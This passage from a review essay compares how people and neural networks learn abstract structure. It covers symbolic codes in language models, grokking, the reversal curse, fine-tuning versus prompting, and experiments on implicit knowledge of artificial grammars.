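where fᵢ is the vector for a word, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary networks arrive at codes of this form on their own. They fitted the formula to a network's internal vectors, replaced those vectors with the formula's, and checked whether the network still gave the right output. They began with recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters. A formula whose roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list worked in at least 99.98% of cases for all ten networks. A formula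 that gave every letter the same role did very badly. Feedforward networks and transformers gave similar results on this and two other tasks.

Next they examined seven large language models. A model's vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence contained much of the sentence, since a separately trained network could often reconstruct every word from it. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", the formula's vectors worked perfectly. For more varied sentences, roles based on a word's position worked better than roles based on its grammatical function. The models' vectors seem to record word order more than grammar.

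This didn't show that the models themselves used the structure, so the researchers replaced the input vectors of one model, GPT-OSS-20b, while it did arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar tasks. Its behaviour stayed largely the same. When they edited a vector so that *clever* described the lawyer instead of the doctor, the model behaved as if the sentence had changed. Each number in these vectors means little by itself. McCoy, a linguist at Yale, compared this to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a picture only from a distance, according to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026).

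An important limitation of the method is that the researchers have to propose the roles. A formula with detailed roles can reproduce one with simpler roles, so a good fit doesn't establish exactly which roles the model uses. But some reasonable formulas fit poorly, which shows that a good fit was far from guaranteed.

Researchers draw different conclusions from this about the human mind. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly has been some of the strongest evidence that minds are symbolic systems. They argue that this evidence is weaker now that networks have similar abilities. Yang and colleagues see the symbolic view as partly vindicated, because their network succeeded by developing a form of symbol processing. Both conclusions leave little support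 for the claim that symbol processing has to be innate.

### Logical rules

Repeats are a very simple kind of rule. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) studied more complex ones in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (accepted for the February 2026 issue of the *Journal of Memory and Language*). People and models had to work out the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy", from sets of objects that varied in colour, size and shape. After each set, they found out which objects were wudsy. The hidden rule could be as simple as "blue" or as complicated as "the same shape as the yellow object".

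The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules, New Study Finds* reports that on rules that need only "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4 got 90.8% right in the last quarter of the trials, people got 93.2%, and Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, got 96.9%. The models did worse on rules that need first-order logic, which has variables and words like "every" and "some".

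When the researchers asked GPT-4 to state its rule before it sorted the objects, its answers on the simpler kind of rule matched the stated rule 96.3% of the time. But it found a rule equivalent to the hidden one only 44.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a program that searches through combinations of logical symbols. GPT-4 tended to write long chains of "and" and "or" where a short rule with a variable would have been enough.

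The difference matters for new items. If all the objects are circles or squares, "the same shape as the yellow object" gives the same answers as "a circle if the yellow object is a circle, or a square if it is a square". Only the first rule still works for triangles. A high score on familiar shapes doesn't show which rule was learned, although asking for the rule can help. GPT-4 is now several years old, so newer models may state such rules much better.

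Loo and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-7B on some of the human answers. The model's predictions then explained 84.8% of the variation in people's answers to other lists of objects, more than the program with logical symbols. This suggests that people's learning may be less like a search through logical formulas than psychologists had assumed. The result is weaker evidence that language models naturally learn as people do, since the researchers had trained this one to imitate human answers.

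### Items that are new to the network

Marcus's original argument was about items that never occur in training, but the experiments on language models test something easier. Yang and colleagues used random words, but all of them had appeared many times in Llama's training text. McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula without sentences that had *scientist* as the subject, and it still worked for those sentences. This is good evidence that the models combine words and roles systematically, but their training text surely included sentences about scientists doing things.

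Li and Webb came closer with a test that reversed the roles of tokens that had appeared only as A or only as B in training. When every token had been limited to one role, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed the test, even though they did well on new problems that kept the usual roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 10,000 scored perfectly. A network can therefore learn to use a familiar item in a role new to that item, but whether it does depends on the training.

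A token that never occurred in training would be harder for a network to handle. Two copies of it have the same starting vector, so a head that compares tokens might still detect the match. But the network would then have to produce the token as its answer, and training would only have lowered that token's probability, which is the problem Marcus described in 1999. In practice this seldom arises, because language models build unfamiliar words, such as invented names or *pepulative*, from tokens that did occur in training.

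For most uses, then, the question is how reliably a model handles familiar pieces in unfamiliar combinations. Llama got 95% on ABA and ABB, while a program of a few lines that compared the words would get 100%. People's usual scores in transfer experiments are far lower than Llama's, but they had to discover much more complicated patterns.

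## What makes training produce knowledge that carries over

Li and Webb's small transformers could learn a code for "same as the first" or fail to, depending largely on how varied their training problems were. Experiments on people and models suggest that whether knowledge carries over depends partly on how varied the examples are and whether the learner reorganizes them afterwards. For a language model, it also depends on whether the information is in its weights or in its prompt.

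### Varied examples

In "is cooking", "is working" and "is going", "is" and "-ing" stay the same while the verb between them changes. In *Variability and Detection of Invariant Structure* (2002), Rebecca Gómez tested under what conditions adults and 18-month-olds learn links like this. Participants heard strings of three invented words, such as *pel wadim rud*. The first word determined the last. For example, *pel* always went with *rud*, and *vot* with *jic*. For the adults, the middle word came from a set of 2, 6, 12 or 24 words, depending on the group.

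In the test, people had to accept *pel wadim rud* and reject *pel wadim jic*. Both *pel wadim* and *wadim jic* had occurred in training, so knowing which words can be neighbours was no help. The transitional probabilities are:

P(wadim | pel) = 1/2 with two middle words, 1/24 with 24

P(rud | wadim) = 1/3 with any number of middle words

P(rud | pel two words earlier) = 1 with any number of middle words

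The adults did poorly with small sets of middle words and particularly well with a set of 24. Gómez suggested that learners concentrate on neighbouring words when these are fairly predictable and otherwise pick up links between more distant words.

In *Reduction of Uncertainty in Human Sequential Learning* (2003), Onnis, Christiansen and colleagues, including Gómez, repeated the experiment with 60 students. Every student heard 432 strings. With two middle words, there were six different strings, each played 72 times. With 24 middle words, there were 72 different strings, each played six times. The correct strings in the test had all occurred in training, so a student could pass by memorizing them. Students who memorized whole strings should have done better with six than with 72, because six are easier to memorize, but the students did worse with six.

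More variety isn't always better, though. When Onnis and colleagues used only one middle word, students got nearly everything right. The students may have memorized the three strings, although that doesn't explain why others had trouble with six. Onnis and colleagues think that a middle word that never changes gives learners nothing to predict, so they attend to the other two words. When a second group of students read the strings on a screen, the number of middle words made no reliable difference.

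Very young infants may not benefit from variety. *The Developmental Trajectory of Nonadjacent Dependency Learning*, a follow-up with younger infants, found that 12-month-olds failed to learn nonadjacent dependencies and that the ability begins to appear by 15 months. The effect of variety doesn't seem to require anything specifically human, since *A liquid-state model of variability effects in learning nonadjacent dependencies* (Fitz, 2011) describes a network that behaves similarly.

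Variety also helps transformers, but probably for a different reason. A network trained on the version with six strings can predict the last word with zero penalty either by storing the strings or by learning the three links. With 72 strings, learning the links is a much more compact solution. If the middle word is new every time, stored strings are useless. Edelman and colleagues' transformers were in this situation, and Li and Webb's largest training sets came close to it.

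A network that had memorized its training strings would have passed Gómez's test however many different middle words it was trained on, but people failed when there were only a few. Variety seems to change what people attend to, whereas it makes memorizing less useful to a network. The human experiments don't quite show that knowledge carries over, because the test included no new middle words.

### A night's sleep

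Learners may also need time to reorganize what they have learned. Garber and Fiser (2025) tested this in *Structure transfer and consolidation in visual implicit learning*, using abstract shapes instead of words. Each scene contained three pairs of shapes on a grid of nine squares. The two shapes in a pair always appeared in the same arrangement, but nothing separated one pair from the next, so people could discover the pairs only by seeing many scenes. The experiment had three stages:

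1. Participants watched 160 scenes in which all the pairs had the same orientation. For half of the participants they were all horizontal, and for the other half they were all vertical.
2. After a break, participants watched scenes made from new shapes. Two of the new pairs were horizontal and two were vertical.
3. Participants compared real pairs with false ones and chose the more familiar. Guessing would give 50%.

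A person who has learned that pairs tend to be horizontal should find the new horizontal pairs easier to learn. At the end, Garber and Fiser asked participants what they had noticed. Most reported no pairs, and the researchers call them implicit learners. Explicit learners had noticed that some shapes kept appearing together. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the new shapes.

| Break | Implicit, old orientation | Implicit, new orientation | Explicit, old orientation | Explicit, new orientation |
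|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 49.1 | 57.8 | 67.6 | 58.1 |
| 12 hours, overnight | 58.8 | 46.8 | 66.7 | 51.2 |
| 12 hours, awake | 51.8 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 62.5 |
| 24 hours, with a night's sleep | 59.1 | 48.1 | 80.4 | 69.6 |

After two minutes, implicit learners learned only the pairs with the new orientation, apparently because their memory of the first pairs interfered with similar new ones. After a night's sleep, they learned only the pairs with the old orientation. Their average across both kinds of pair hardly changed, so sleep affected which pairs they learned more than how much they learned.

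After a day awake, implicit learners scored close to chance on both kinds. The time of day doesn't explain this, because the group with the 24-hour break did the second part at the same time of day and showed the same pattern as the overnight group. But the awake group did not differ significantly from either group that had slept. The experiments are good evidence that a break with sleep changes what people learn next, but weaker evidence that only sleep can do this.

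Explicit learners did better with the old orientation in every experiment, even after two minutes, though the difference was significant only when Garber and Fiser combined the experiments. They had also learned the first pairs better than implicit learners (67.9% against 55.0% in the experiment with the two-minute break), so perhaps they transferred more just because they knew more. To test this, the researchers selected implicit learners whose scores on the first pairs matched those of the explicit learners. These implicit learners still did better with the new orientation after two minutes and with the old one after a night. The difference was no longer significant in the 24-hour experiment, where the selected group was much smaller than the original.

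In a further experiment, Garber and Fiser told 36 people beforehand that the shapes came in pairs. After two minutes, these people scored 72.9% with the old orientation and 52.8% with the new one, which suggests that knowing about the pairs makes immediate transfer possible. But nobody had told them about the orientation, and the other experiments excluded the few people who mentioned it, so explicit learners transferred something they had not reported.

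Garber and Fiser believe that sleep leads to a new description of the pairs, in which orientation becomes a separate feature. Their results fit this explanation, but the effects are small. They did not assign people to the different breaks at random, and they analysed only the first eight test questions about the new shapes because later answers showed a bias.

### Generalization long after memorization

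Networks can also take a long time to get from memorized examples to usable structure. Modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock, is a simple task for studying this. With a modulus of 97, 60 + 50 = 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 sums. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on part of tables like this one and tested them on the rest. Every number was a separate token, so the input didn't show that 13 comes after 12.

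Power and colleagues' most striking example was division modulo 97. Apart from zero, this is the same task as subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. The network trained on half of the problems and got nearly all of them right in fewer than 1,000 steps. But it showed little sign of being able to solve the other half until about 100,000 steps, and it needed almost a million to get nearly all of those right. They call this delayed generalization grokking. They typically found it when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize at all. With more examples, the network improved on the training problems and the unseen ones at about the same time.

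During the delay, the network's training score could barely improve, but its weights were still changing. In some networks trained on modular addition, the weights for the different numbers ended up arranged in a circle. This suits the task because adding a number means moving a fixed distance around the circle, so the answer wraps around without a separate rule.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, makes generalization easier. The reduction was 0.1% in most of these experiments, and large weights persist only if training on the examples keeps reinforcing them. On one task, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most of the other methods Power and colleagues tried. Forgetting in PARSER similarly removes groups of syllables that don't recur. But weight decay isn't essential, because the network that took almost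 a million steps to learn division didn't use it.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay to the overall size of the weights. A network can fit its training examples with large weights, but it does well on new examples only if the size of its weights is within a narrower range. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images and text, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports that grokking also occurs outside neural networks, in methods as simple as linear regression.

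Grokking resembles the effect of sleep in that knowledge of the structure becomes usable only after a delay. But the networks go through their training problems many thousands of times during the delay, whereas Garber and Fiser's participants saw no scenes during the break. The sleeping brain may replay what it has seen, which would make the two cases more alike, but Garber and Fiser didn't measure brain activity. The networks had also memorized their training problems almost perfectly before they generalized, while the implicit learners knew very little about the first pairs. Finally, the networks solved new problems written in the old symbols, while the people learned pairs of new shapes.

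### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Large language models often memorize a fact in training without being able to use it in other ways. The best-known example is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) described in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Given the description, as in training, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but given the name, it produced the right description 0.1% of the time. For other facts, the training sentences put the name first, and when given one of those descriptions, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

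The training penalty helps explain this. When the description comes first, training raises p(name | description) but does not directly raise p(description | name). These are different quantities, just as the letter after a *q* in English is almost always *u*, even though the letter before a *u* is usually not *q*. When the fact was in the prompt instead, the models could easily reverse it.

Variety didn't help in this case. The training set contained 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and description in the same order. Berglund and colleagues also included other facts in both orders so that the model could learn that facts are reversible, but that didn't help either.

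They found a similar asymmetry in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The gap is much smaller in newer models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it. For stored facts, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it reasoned before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so Calderon and colleagues think the models have the link in both directions but can't always recall it. This test is less direct than the one with invented facts, because the models may have read some of the Wikipedia facts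 in both orders.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's success on reversals from almost zero to 50% by changing its training data. But a model that succeeds may still store the two directions separately, rather than as a single fact it can use either way. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs of this when they studied other training methods that improve reversals.

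The reversal curse is part of a wider difference between fine-tuning and learning from a prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information in both ways. On the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, the model got nearly every reversal right with the facts in its prompt and almost none after fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger set of facts by replacing the words in real ones with nonsense, so that "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony" together imply that gruds are rony. The prompt again gave better results overall, but fine-tuning now did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts in the set pointed to the same answer. Neither method did well on a category when the only information about it was which larger category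 it belonged to.

Their remedy was to let the model draw the conclusions before the fine-tuning:

1. Put each training sentence in a prompt and ask the model to rephrase and reverse it.
2. Put the whole training set in a prompt and ask what follows from each document in combination with the rest.
3. Add the answers to the training set and fine-tune the model on all of it.

This made fine-tuning about as good as the prompt on the celebrities, and better than the prompt on many of the other tests. Everything in the additional sentences followed from the originals. The procedure seems closer than grokking to what Garber and Fiser think happens during sleep, because the learner describes old material in a new way. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, and point out that the nonsense words may have made some of the tasks harder.

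Facts learned by fine-tuning may also be stored in the wrong place in the network. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on pairs of facts, such as which gene is active in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets that gene (mecasermin). The models recalled 97 to 100% of the facts, but correctly answered only 5 to 18% of questions that required chaining two of them, such as which drug targets the gene active in the embryo.

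A transformer computes its answer in a series of layers, and it seems to combine facts mostly in the middle ones. Dai and colleagues copied the model's internal code for the first item in the question from one layer to another. For one model with seven billion weights, this raised accuracy from 12% to 50%, and the largest gains came from moving codes from early or late layers into the middle. The information was therefore already in the model, but often not where the model could use it. The 50% is an upper limit because the researchers chose the layers that worked best. Copying the code for an unrelated fact gave only 19%, and letting the model reason in writing gave 39%.

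Fine-tuning seems to stop too early to solve this. Once the model has memorized the facts, the penalty is close to zero and its weights hardly change. Dai and colleagues kept the weights changing by adding a second penalty for the difference between a middle layer's code and a later layer's. This nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions in two models and raised it by about a fifth in two others.

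Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, show that fine-tuning can work better than putting examples in the prompt. They taught 18 models artificial grammars and tested whether they gave well-formed strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, every fine-tuned model eventually scored above 0.99. With 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. When some of the grammar's rules changed, fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods did well only on the grammar closest to the original. Repeating strings in the prompt was worse than adding new ones.

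The two sets of results are compatible. Learning a grammar means combining information from many examples, and changing the weights does this well. Reversing a fact or combining two facts requires access to particular sentences, which a model can look up if they are in its prompt.

### The same material for people and models

Han and McClelland (2025) compared people and fine-tuned models in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*. Both learned an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. The training statements compared only neighbours in the ranking and always named the two people in the same order. If the ranking was Lincoln, Presley, Kennedy, Einstein, Roosevelt, a learner might see "Lincoln is better than Presley" and "Lincoln is worse than Presley" and have to mark each as true or false. The test added statements with the names reversed and comparisons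 between people further apart in the ranking.

Of 72 participants, 54 learned the statements well enough to be included. They averaged about 88% on the test and did well on every type of question. Han and McClelland also fine-tuned three models with around 70 billion weights until the models got every training statement right. These models averaged about 76% on the test and were at chance on reversals. They needed about 35 repetitions to reach 90% on the training statements, while people needed ten. With the statements in the prompt, models passed 90% within two repetitions and did better on the test than fine-tuned models, but worse than people. Their answers also depended more than people's did on whether the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as one would expect, or below.

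Many participants reorganized the material without being told to. According to their own reports, 29 had the whole ranking in mind while learning, and 37 did during the test. Those who used the ranking in the test scored about ten percentage points higher than the rest and were quicker on comparisons that required several steps. The others seemed to remember separate statements and combine them when a question came up. The increase from learning to test suggests that some people worked out the ranking only when the test gave them a reason to, as Redington and Chater had argued could happen with artificial grammars.

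When Han and McClelland gave one of the models the complete ranking in its prompt, it answered almost perfectly. So it could use a ranking, but fine-tuning on the separate statements had not led it to form one. Part of the gap between people and models may come from the test, because people had time to think before answering, while the models wrote out their reasoning only in some of the prompting experiments. The comparison also excludes participants who learned the statements poorly, and newer models might do better.

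## Knowledge that people can use but not state

Many of Han and McClelland's participants could explain how they worked out their answers about the chess ranking. People in grammar experiments can say much less about how they sort strings, and Arthur Reber took this as evidence that their knowledge is unconscious.

*Conscious versus unconscious learning of structure* (Dienes, 2012) describes two other reasons people may say little. Someone who accepted a string because it resembled one they remembered may not mention this if they think the experimenter only wants to hear about rules. Someone who half suspects a rule may keep quiet in case it is wrong.

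### Asking how sure people are

People who can't describe what they know can still say how confident they are. In 1995, Dienes and three colleagues recommended asking people how confident they were after every answer, and proposed two ways to use the replies.

The guessing criterion uses only the answers that people say were pure guesses. If these are right more often than chance, people have knowledge they don't know they have. Suppose someone judges 60 strings, half of them well-formed, and says that 20 of the judgments were guesses. Guessing would get about 10 right. If 13 are right, or 65%, the person may know something about the grammar without realizing it. But someone flipping a coin would do at least this well about 13% of the time, so researchers need to combine many people's answers.

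The zero-correlation criterion compares confidence with accuracy. People who know when they know something should be more confident when they are right. If their confidence is the same whether they are right or wrong, but they score above chance, the criterion counts their knowledge as unconscious. In this example, two people each get three out of five strings right and rate their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain):

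| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Difference between means |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 80, 70, 60 (mean 70) | 60, 50 (mean 55) | 15 |
| Second person | 70, 60, 50 (mean 60) | 70, 50 (mean 60) | 0 |

Only the first person has some idea which answers to trust, though five strings are too few to show this in practice. This method can also measure the last of the five abilities in the first section, knowing when to trust one's knowledge.

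The two criteria often give different results. People typically score above chance when they say they are guessing, which indicates some unconscious knowledge. They are also more accurate when they are more confident, which indicates some conscious knowledge, so most people seem to have both kinds.

People might also say they are guessing when they have a faint idea of the answer. Dienes and Seth tried to prevent this with a bet. After judging each string, people could bet either on their judgment or on a 50% chance of drawing the winning card from two they had just shuffled. They lost nothing if the bet failed, so anyone with the slightest confidence in their judgment should have bet on it. People sometimes chose the cards even though about 60% of their judgments in those cases were right, which made their judgment the better bet.

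### Knowing that a phrase is wrong and knowing why

A native speaker of English is sure that "a red big car" is wrong and should be "a big red car". Most speakers can't say why, because they have never heard of the rule that puts size before colour. Both criteria would count this knowledge as conscious, since the speaker isn't guessing and is confident for good reason, but the speaker is conscious only that the phrase is wrong, not of the rule it breaks.

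Dienes and Scott (2005), in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge. Judgment knowledge is knowledge that a particular item fits the structure, for example that the string MSVS is well-formed. Structural knowledge is what the person knows about how the material is organized, for example that a string can begin with M. It could consist of rules, remembered fragments or the strengths of connections in a network. Confidence ratings show only whether people are aware of their judgment knowledge.

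To find out about structural knowledge, Dienes and Scott asked people to choose a basis for every answer:

| Basis | What it meant | Aware of knowing the answer? | Aware of why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | They could as well have flipped a coin | No | No |
| Intuition | They had some confidence but no idea why | Yes | No |
| Rules | They used a rule that they could state if asked | Yes | Yes |
| Memory | They remembered strings or parts of strings | Yes | Yes |

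In the first experiment, 25 volunteers copied out strings from one of two grammars. They then judged 58 strings, half from each grammar, twice. The two-group design was the one Dienes and Altmann had used with colours. The volunteers got 64% right overall. They attributed 81% of their answers to a guess or intuition, and 19% to rules or memory.

Answers with a conscious basis were right 76% of the time, compared with 65% for guesses and intuitions. This comparison includes only 15 people, because the others did not give both kinds of answer in both rounds.

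People tended to get the same string wrong both times when they relied on rules or memory, but their errors were less consistent when they relied on guesses or intuition. Arthur Reber had predicted this difference, since repeated errors are a sign of mistaken beliefs about the strings. However, only ten people gave enough answers of both kinds to compare.

Dienes and Scott's second experiment, with 80 people, tested whether the two kinds of knowledge depend on attention. The researchers asked half of them to search for rules while studying the strings, and the other half to memorize the strings. Half of each group also had to call out random numbers in time with a metronome. Neither instruction had a reliable effect on the overall score, which averaged 66%. Answers based on guesses and intuition were about 60% correct whatever people had been doing. Answers based on rules and memory were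 generally more than 70% correct, but they fell to 60% among those who searched for rules while calling out numbers.

We would expect this if looking for rules takes conscious effort and the other kind of learning doesn't. The result also suggests that people weren't choosing the categories at random. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because some of the differences were barely significant. Hayes and Broadbent had earlier run an experiment in which people interacted with a simulated person on a computer, and they also found that a distracting task affected two kinds of learning differently. Green and Shanks later failed to reproduce that finding.

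Dienes suggests that structural knowledge might be hard to report because it may consist of the strengths of connections between neurons. Neurons pass on activity but not the strengths of their connections, so the parts of the brain that monitor a person's own thoughts would never receive this knowledge. A language model's weights likewise shape its answers without being part of its input, which may limit how much of its learning the model can report.

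### Trying not to use what one has learned

The tests described so far depend on what people say about themselves or how they bet. In 1991, the psychologist Larry Jacoby proposed a more indirect method, process dissociation. It assumes that people can choose not to use knowledge they are aware of.

Suppose people learn a sequence, then see part of it and pick the next item from three options, only one of which continues the pattern. Someone who knows nothing will pick that option about 33% of the time. The researchers first ask people to continue the pattern, then to break it. A person who picks the item that continues the pattern 60% of the time in the first part and 10% in the second can control their knowledge. A person who picks it 45% of the time in both parts has learned something but can't avoid using it.

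*Can unconscious knowledge allow control in sequence learning?* (Fu, Dienes and Fu, 2010) compared this measure with people's own statements about how confident they were. When people said they were guessing, they were no more likely to continue the pattern when trying to continue it than when trying to break it. When they said they had some confidence, they had some control over whether they continued it.

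But control doesn't always go with awareness. Dienes cites two experiments in which people who had learned two grammars could choose which one to apply, even while they believed they were guessing. We can also infer little about structural knowledge from control. An English speaker can write "a red big car" on purpose without knowing the rule it breaks. Failures of control are more informative, because if people keep picking well-formed strings when they are trying to pick ill-formed ones, and have plenty of time, they probably don't know which are which.

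### People with amnesia

Researchers can also separate the two kinds of knowledge by studying people with amnesia. Knowlton, Ramus and Squire, in *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* (1992), had 13 patients with amnesia and 14 people without memory problems study strings from a grammar. The patients sorted new strings as well as the others did, but they were worse at recognizing the strings they had studied. They also did worse when asked to judge new strings by comparing them with the ones they remembered.

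In Knowlton and Squire's later experiment, which balanced chunk strength, the 11 patients recalled on average none of a short story some time after hearing it, while the control group recalled about 5 of its 21 parts. But the patients' judgments of strings work out to 59% correct, against 61% for the control group. People therefore don't seem to need good deliberate memory of the training strings to sort new ones.

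The patients may still have been conscious of what they knew. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, point out that someone can forget an event and still be aware of what they learned from it. A patient might know that a certain tone means a shock is coming, but not remember any earlier shocks.

Ritchie (2006), in *Amnesia, Memory, and the Implicit/Explicit Learning Distinction*, replies that some patients lose both kinds of memory. One patient could define only 16% of a set of words that had entered the language since his amnesia began, while a control group could define 84%. His case shows that such patients exist, but he was not in Knowlton and Squire's experiment.

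A second objection is that a single, weakened memory could produce the same results. A vague memory of twenty strings may be enough to tell whether a new string resembles them, but it helps less in distinguishing an old string from a similar new one. Kinder and Shanks (2001), in *Amnesia and the declarative/nondeclarative distinction*, used a simple recurrent network for both tasks. They reproduced the patients' pattern of good sorting and poor recognition by lowering the network's learning rate. Nosofsky and Zaki, in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals* (1998), explained a similar contrast with a model that stores only examples. They also found a contrast that closely matched it in healthy people tested after different delays.

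Curtis (2017), in *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory*, imitated amnesia in healthy people by giving them less time to study. This also reproduced the contrast between sorting and recognition. But neither these experiments nor his single-memory model could fully explain some other findings about amnesia, such as patients' ability to complete words they had seen when given the beginnings. Separate memory systems may exist, but the results of the grammar experiments can be explained without them.

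Patients with amnesia may also not learn grammars normally. Channon and her colleagues reported in *Is implicit learning spared in amnesia?* that patients were significantly less sensitive than controls to which letter pairs were familiar. And explicit knowledge isn't always poor in amnesia. *Learning strategies in amnesia* (2008) found that patients had good explicit knowledge of a different task, in which they had to learn uncertain categories.

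### What critics require of a test

Paul Reber (2013) attributes much of the controversy to the difficulty of proving that awareness is absent. Shanks and St. John propose two conditions an experiment must meet before a failure to find awareness counts as evidence.

Their information criterion requires researchers to ask about the knowledge people actually used. People who sort strings by letter pairs can't be expected to describe the grammar. The critics also cite an experiment by Lewicki and colleagues in which people had to find a target in one of four quarters of a screen. On every seventh trial, the target's position depended on where it had been on four of the previous six. After thousands of trials people responded faster, and they slowed down when the rule changed, but nobody could say which four trials mattered.

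However, people didn't need the whole rule to get faster. Shanks and St. John worked out that the sixth trial alone helped predict where the target would appear next. For example, when the target was in one particular quarter on that trial, it was twice as likely to appear next in some quarters as in others. A person could have noticed and reported this, and Lewicki and colleagues would still have classed them as unaware.

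The sensitivity criterion is that the test of awareness must be at least as good at detecting conscious knowledge as the test of performance. Asking people to describe what they learned gives them no memory cues, whereas the sorting test shows them a string. Researchers should therefore make the two tests as similar as possible. When Perruchet and Pacteau showed people separate letter pairs, only 3 of the 25 old pairs seemed less familiar than any new pair. The letter-by-letter questions of Dienes and colleagues, described in the first section, were even more sensitive than their sorting test. Shanks and St. John conclude that people consciously know enough fragments to explain their scores.

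Arthur Reber and his colleagues replied that people might answer these questions using unconscious knowledge, choosing a letter because it just feels right. Shanks and St. John think this unlikely when people have time to reflect, but they concede that assuming only conscious knowledge affects such a test is a strong assumption. They add that if researchers reject these tests and rely on verbal reports, they may never meet the sensitivity criterion.

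This disagreement is partly about what "conscious" means. For Dienes, knowledge is conscious only if the person is aware of having it, so a correct choice between letters shows knowledge but not awareness. His definition seems closer to ordinary usage. English speakers would do very well on a multiple-choice test of adjective order, but it would be odd to conclude that they had been conscious of the rule. The information criterion is harder to answer because it applies under either definition. People who can't state a grammar don't have unconscious knowledge of it if they learned only pairs of letters.

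Newell and Shanks (2014) extended the criticism beyond grammar learning in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, arguing that psychologists had greatly overstated unconscious influences on decisions. They argued that a measure of awareness should be reliable, relevant, immediate and sensitive. Dienes and Scott's questions do well on two of these criteria, because people gave the basis of each answer straight away and did not have to describe a particular rule. The questions do less well on reliability. In the second experiment, people's average confidence in the answers they called guesses was 56%, though by definition it should have been 50%.

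Several replies to Newell and Shanks accepted the call for better measures but not the general scepticism. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014) argued in *Better tests of consciousness are needed* that people's reports are sometimes the best evidence of what they experience. Sher and Winkielman (2014) argued that people are likely to have knowledge they can't report because of how the mind is organized. Even Shanks has written, according to Dienes, that describing what he had just learned in one of these experiments seemed to take "a Herculean effort". He doesn't regard that as evidence of unconscious knowledge, but both sides agree that the difficulty needs explaining.

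### Selecting people who seem unaware

A separate objection is statistical. Researchers often test everyone's awareness, select the people who do no better than chance, and show that these people still learned something. But if the test is short, many of those people may actually be aware.

Suppose everyone in an experiment has the same conscious knowledge, which gives them a 60% chance of getting each question right on an awareness test. With 20 questions, about a quarter of them will get 10 or fewer right through bad luck. The researchers will call this group unaware, but its members know as much as everyone else, so they will still score above chance at sorting strings. If they took the awareness test again, they would average 60%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is a particular concern when researchers group people after the experiment using a single measure, as Garber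 and Fiser did with their implicit and explicit learners.

The guessing criterion has a similar weakness, because it selects answers instead of people. In Dienes and Scott's second experiment, people got 57% right when they gave their confidence as 50%. Some of these answers may have been based on conscious knowledge that people failed to report. If such answers were 70% correct and real guesses were 50% correct, 35% of the supposed guesses would have to be of this kind:

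0.35 × 70% + 0.65 × 50% = 57%

That is a lot of mistakes, but it is possible when people have to rate dozens of strings. The same explanation for the 60% in the betting experiment would require half of the bets on the card to be mistakes. This seems less likely, since people had a reason to think about the choice, although some may have picked the card for variety. The betting results are therefore better evidence of unconscious judgment knowledge than ratings alone.

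Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring awareness more than once. They could use one set of answers to select people who score at chance, then another to check whether those people still do. They could also analyse everyone's results together and estimate the error in the awareness test, instead of treating a low score as proof that someone knows nothing.

### Learning without being asked to study

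Memorizing strings may itself encourage conscious learning. In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge after Limited Exposure to Artificial Grammars*, Lavrova and Scolari (2025) tried to avoid this by asking 64 students only to retype 50 strings, presented as messages from an alien. Half the students saw strings from a simpler grammar and half from a more complex one. In a surprise test, both groups got 54% right.

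When students had little confidence, they got 52% right with the simpler grammar and 49% with the more complex one, so neither group met the guessing criterion. Higher confidence went with better accuracy only for the complex grammar (59% when highly confident), which suggests that some of the students' knowledge of it was conscious. No student could describe a meaningful pattern in either grammar.

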